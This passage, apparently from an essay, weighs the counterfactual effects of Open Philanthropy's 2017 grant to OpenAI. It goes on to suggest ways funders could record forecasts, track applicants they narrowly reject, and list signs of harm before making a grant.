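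The sceptic is right that a funder has to decide somehow, but a funder who settles on 55% should remember that 45% would have been just as reasonable and would have reversed the decision. Instead of refining the figure, it could look for ways to make harm less likely. For example, it could pay for safety research at a university, which has less scope to speed up a leading company. Safety research can also make AI more useful, though, and so help it spread faster.

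### The history that didn't happen

In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came soon, OpenAI was fairly likely to be one of the most important AI companies. OpenAI has since become one. This makes it more likely that the grant had large effects, but it doesn't show whether those effects were good.

People have tended to judge the grant by the latest news. In 2023 OpenAI promised alignment research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and one commenter declared the grant a success. Another replied that the computation used in training was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of the amount in 2027. Karnofsky had already given up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, and had endorsed Helen Toner as his replacement. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed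 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. More recently the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and its safety committee, which may give the grant's supporters new evidence for their view.

Even complete knowledge of these events wouldn't show what the grant did, because its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercial turn. Critics argue that OpenAI would have been very unlikely to give up a board seat if it had equally good offers elsewhere, so withholding the grant would have slowed it down. Moskovitz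 replies that major early backers routinely get board seats, and that Altman wasn't pressing him for the money.

One critic compares OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, a $30 million grant would give it a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If it already had $200 million, the grant would raise the chance only from 87% to 90%, and if it had $1 billion, the grant would make almost no difference. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered about a third of its spending at that level. But Moskovitz points out that OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion. The grant's effect on speed therefore depends on whether those donors would have paid when asked, which was never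 tested.

Moskovitz paid for the grant, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but he didn't profit from it. Forbes India reports that he, his wife and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI.

### What funders could record now

A funder can't observe what would have happened without its grant, but it can write down its prediction in advance. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have estimated the chance that OpenAI would create a for-profit company by 2020, once assuming it made the grant and once assuming it refused. It could have checked only the first estimate against what happened, but the second would still have been valuable because people who know an outcome easily believe they expected it.

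Funders can get some evidence of what happens when they refuse a grant by tracking the applicants they narrowly reject. If 80% of those applicants raise the same amount elsewhere within a year, a typical grant near the borderline probably pays for work that would mostly have happened anyway. Tracking them costs little, and it tests whether applicants could have found the money elsewhere, which is the part of the counterfactual that matters most in the dispute about OpenAI's funding.

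Funders should also list the signs of harm before making a grant. For a grant to an AI company, these might include the release of a record-setting model within two years, or a fall in the share of staff who work on safety. The funder could estimate the probability of each sign with and without the grant, and decide in advance how to respond if any appeared.

The wording of a forecast matters as much as its numbers. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many of them too imprecise to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy planned to ask, among other things, whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking. After three years of weekly visits, almost any honest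 answer would be yes. A better question would specify the difference, the date and the document in which to look for it. Someone other than the grant's investigator would score the answer.

GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages and has posted some on Metaculus, where outsiders can disagree before the result is known. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been recording forecasts for about a year when it recommended the OpenAI grant, but the grant page contains no numerical ones. If staff wrote any at the time, Coefficient Giving could still publish them.
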